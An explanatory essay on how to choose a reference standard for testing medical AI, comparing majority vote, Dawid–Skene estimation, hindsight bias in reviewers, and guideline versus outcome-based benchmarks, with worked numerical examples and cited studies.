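Suppose three doctors read ten patients' records and judge whether each patient's disease is progressing. The method has estimated from many earlier records that 40% of such patients are progressing. Doctors A and B each recognise half of the real progressions and raise a false alarm for 5% of stable patients. Doctor C recognises 95% and raises a false alarm for 10%. All three see progression in three of the ten patients, only C sees it in another three, and nobody sees it in the last four.

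For the patients where only C sees progression:

- Progressing: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.095
- Stable: 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.054

The probability of progression is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.054), or 64%, although two of the three doctors said no. Now take two AI models. Model X reports progression only in the three patients on whom all the doctors agree, and model Y also reports it in the three where only C does. Their scores out of 10 are:

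| Reference standard | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10 | 7 |
| Average agreement with a randomly chosen doctor | 9 | 8 |
| Dawid–Skene, most likely answer | 7 | 10 |
| Dawid–Skene, keeping the probabilities | 8.0 | 8.9 |

X wins under the first two methods and Y under the last two, although neither model changed a single answer.

Pullin and colleagues describe five dentists who looked for decay in X-rays of 3,689 teeth. Four rarely mistook a healthy tooth for a decayed one but were less good at recognising decay. The fifth was better at recognising decay but more often mistook healthy teeth for decayed ones. Only the fifth dentist saw decay in 789 of the teeth, so a majority vote would call all of those healthy.

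Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters' answers are independent of one another, given the true answer (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). If doctors A and B trained together and overlook the same early signs, the method may treat their agreement as proof of accuracy and conclude that doctor C, who notices those signs, raises too many false alarms.

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimates how often an AI would agree with the next qualified reader, rather than inferring a true answer. This is a more modest target, but the estimates still ranged from 42% to 65% depending on the assumptions. Raw agreement was 55%, with five readers and 1,144 locations on breast cancer slides.

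Choosing the best doctor as the standard may not work either. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues had 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital rate how ill patients were in the same 60 snapshots, then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. No consultant stood out as a "super expert", and a majority vote of all the consultants gave worse models than a vote among only those whose ratings a model could reproduce well. However, the researchers judged the models by whether patients soon died or left intensive care, which is not quite what the consultants were rating, and a consultant who rates consistently can still be wrong.

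### When doctors agree and are mistaken

None of these methods helps much when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as the US practitioners did when they greatly overestimated a smoker's chance of pneumonia. A larger panel would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

A model and experts may err on the same cases, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that either is right. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examines photographs of skin lesions that every neural network in a set had misclassified. Dermatologists were also much less accurate on these images, and they recognised none of the cases of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore advise reviewing a random sample of the cases where a judge and clinicians agree, as well as the cases where they disagree.

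*Position* gives an example in which the order of events matters. An 87-year-old woman took diltiazem for her heart, and the drug made her ankles swell. She was also taking furosemide, a diuretic, for the swelling, and it worsened her low potassium. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which one drug's side effect is mistaken for a new disease and treated with another drug. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that cites medical literature, recommended more furosemide. ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare didn't identify the cascade either.

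One published success can't show how often such tools fail, but this case would make a good trajectory test because a dated record would show whether the swelling began after the diltiazem. Reviewers who followed a heart failure guideline without checking those dates might well approve the wrong answer.

### Judging a decision after learning how it ended

Reviewers who know the outcome can also judge good reasoning too harshly or bad reasoning too kindly. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 Dutch supervisors to score trainee doctors' decisions in six invented cases. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The case has two versions that are identical until the ending, when the patient either recovers or deteriorates from a clot.

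The same reasoning scored an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where the pass mark is 6. About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the process rather than the result, so asking reviewers to judge only the reasoning may not prevent the bias. The experiment doesn't show which score was fairer, because the trainee made a real error in both versions.

Anyone who grades a model on past records risks judging it with hindsight. A reviewer who knows that a patient later had lung cancer may find an early cough more suspicious than it was. Yang and colleagues propose the simplest safeguard, which is to hide from the reviewer everything recorded after the decision.

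### Agreed practice or patient benefit?

Some researchers would keep professional agreement as the standard. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that being correct means fitting a professional standard that is open to interpretation and change. Gitau's example is plasma cells, whose share of the bone marrow helps doctors diagnose a blood cancer. When two specialists disagree about a borderline cell, Gitau says, neither is simply wrong. This view also has a practical argument for it, since hospitals need advice that their staff can recognise and check.

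By contrast, *Position* argues that if doctors' opinions define the right answer, a test can't show that a model is better than doctors, and may even mark it down. It recommends using the results of real treatments instead, preferably from randomised trials. Researchers rarely do this at present. Of 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine, 789 involved treatment, and about 89% of those relied on guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment that used real outcomes.

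What doctors write down as correct may also differ from what they do. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, uses criteria from clinicians. *Position* traces about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts and decisions to guidelines or similar documents, but large studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55–60% of the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on this test even when the doctors have unlimited time and internet access. As in the guideline tests, some of that lead may come from the model listing more of what the documents recommend.

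A compromise is to score AI systems against documents that summarise the evidence. *GAPS* criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the evidence, and derives its own criteria from guidelines. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) uses the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical studies. But as its list of limitations makes clear, this still measures agreement with a text, not whether patients would do better.

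Trials have limits too. They estimate average effects, often in patients healthier than those with long, complicated records, and they don't show how a particular patient weighs a longer life against a risky operation. The right standard therefore depends on the question. For the 86-year-old woman with heart failure and a growing nodule, a tester can check the nodule's growth rate by calculation and check the model's estimate of cancer risk against research. Good doctors may disagree about whether to leave the nodule alone, so the tester should accept any option that informed doctors would defend and that fits her wishes.
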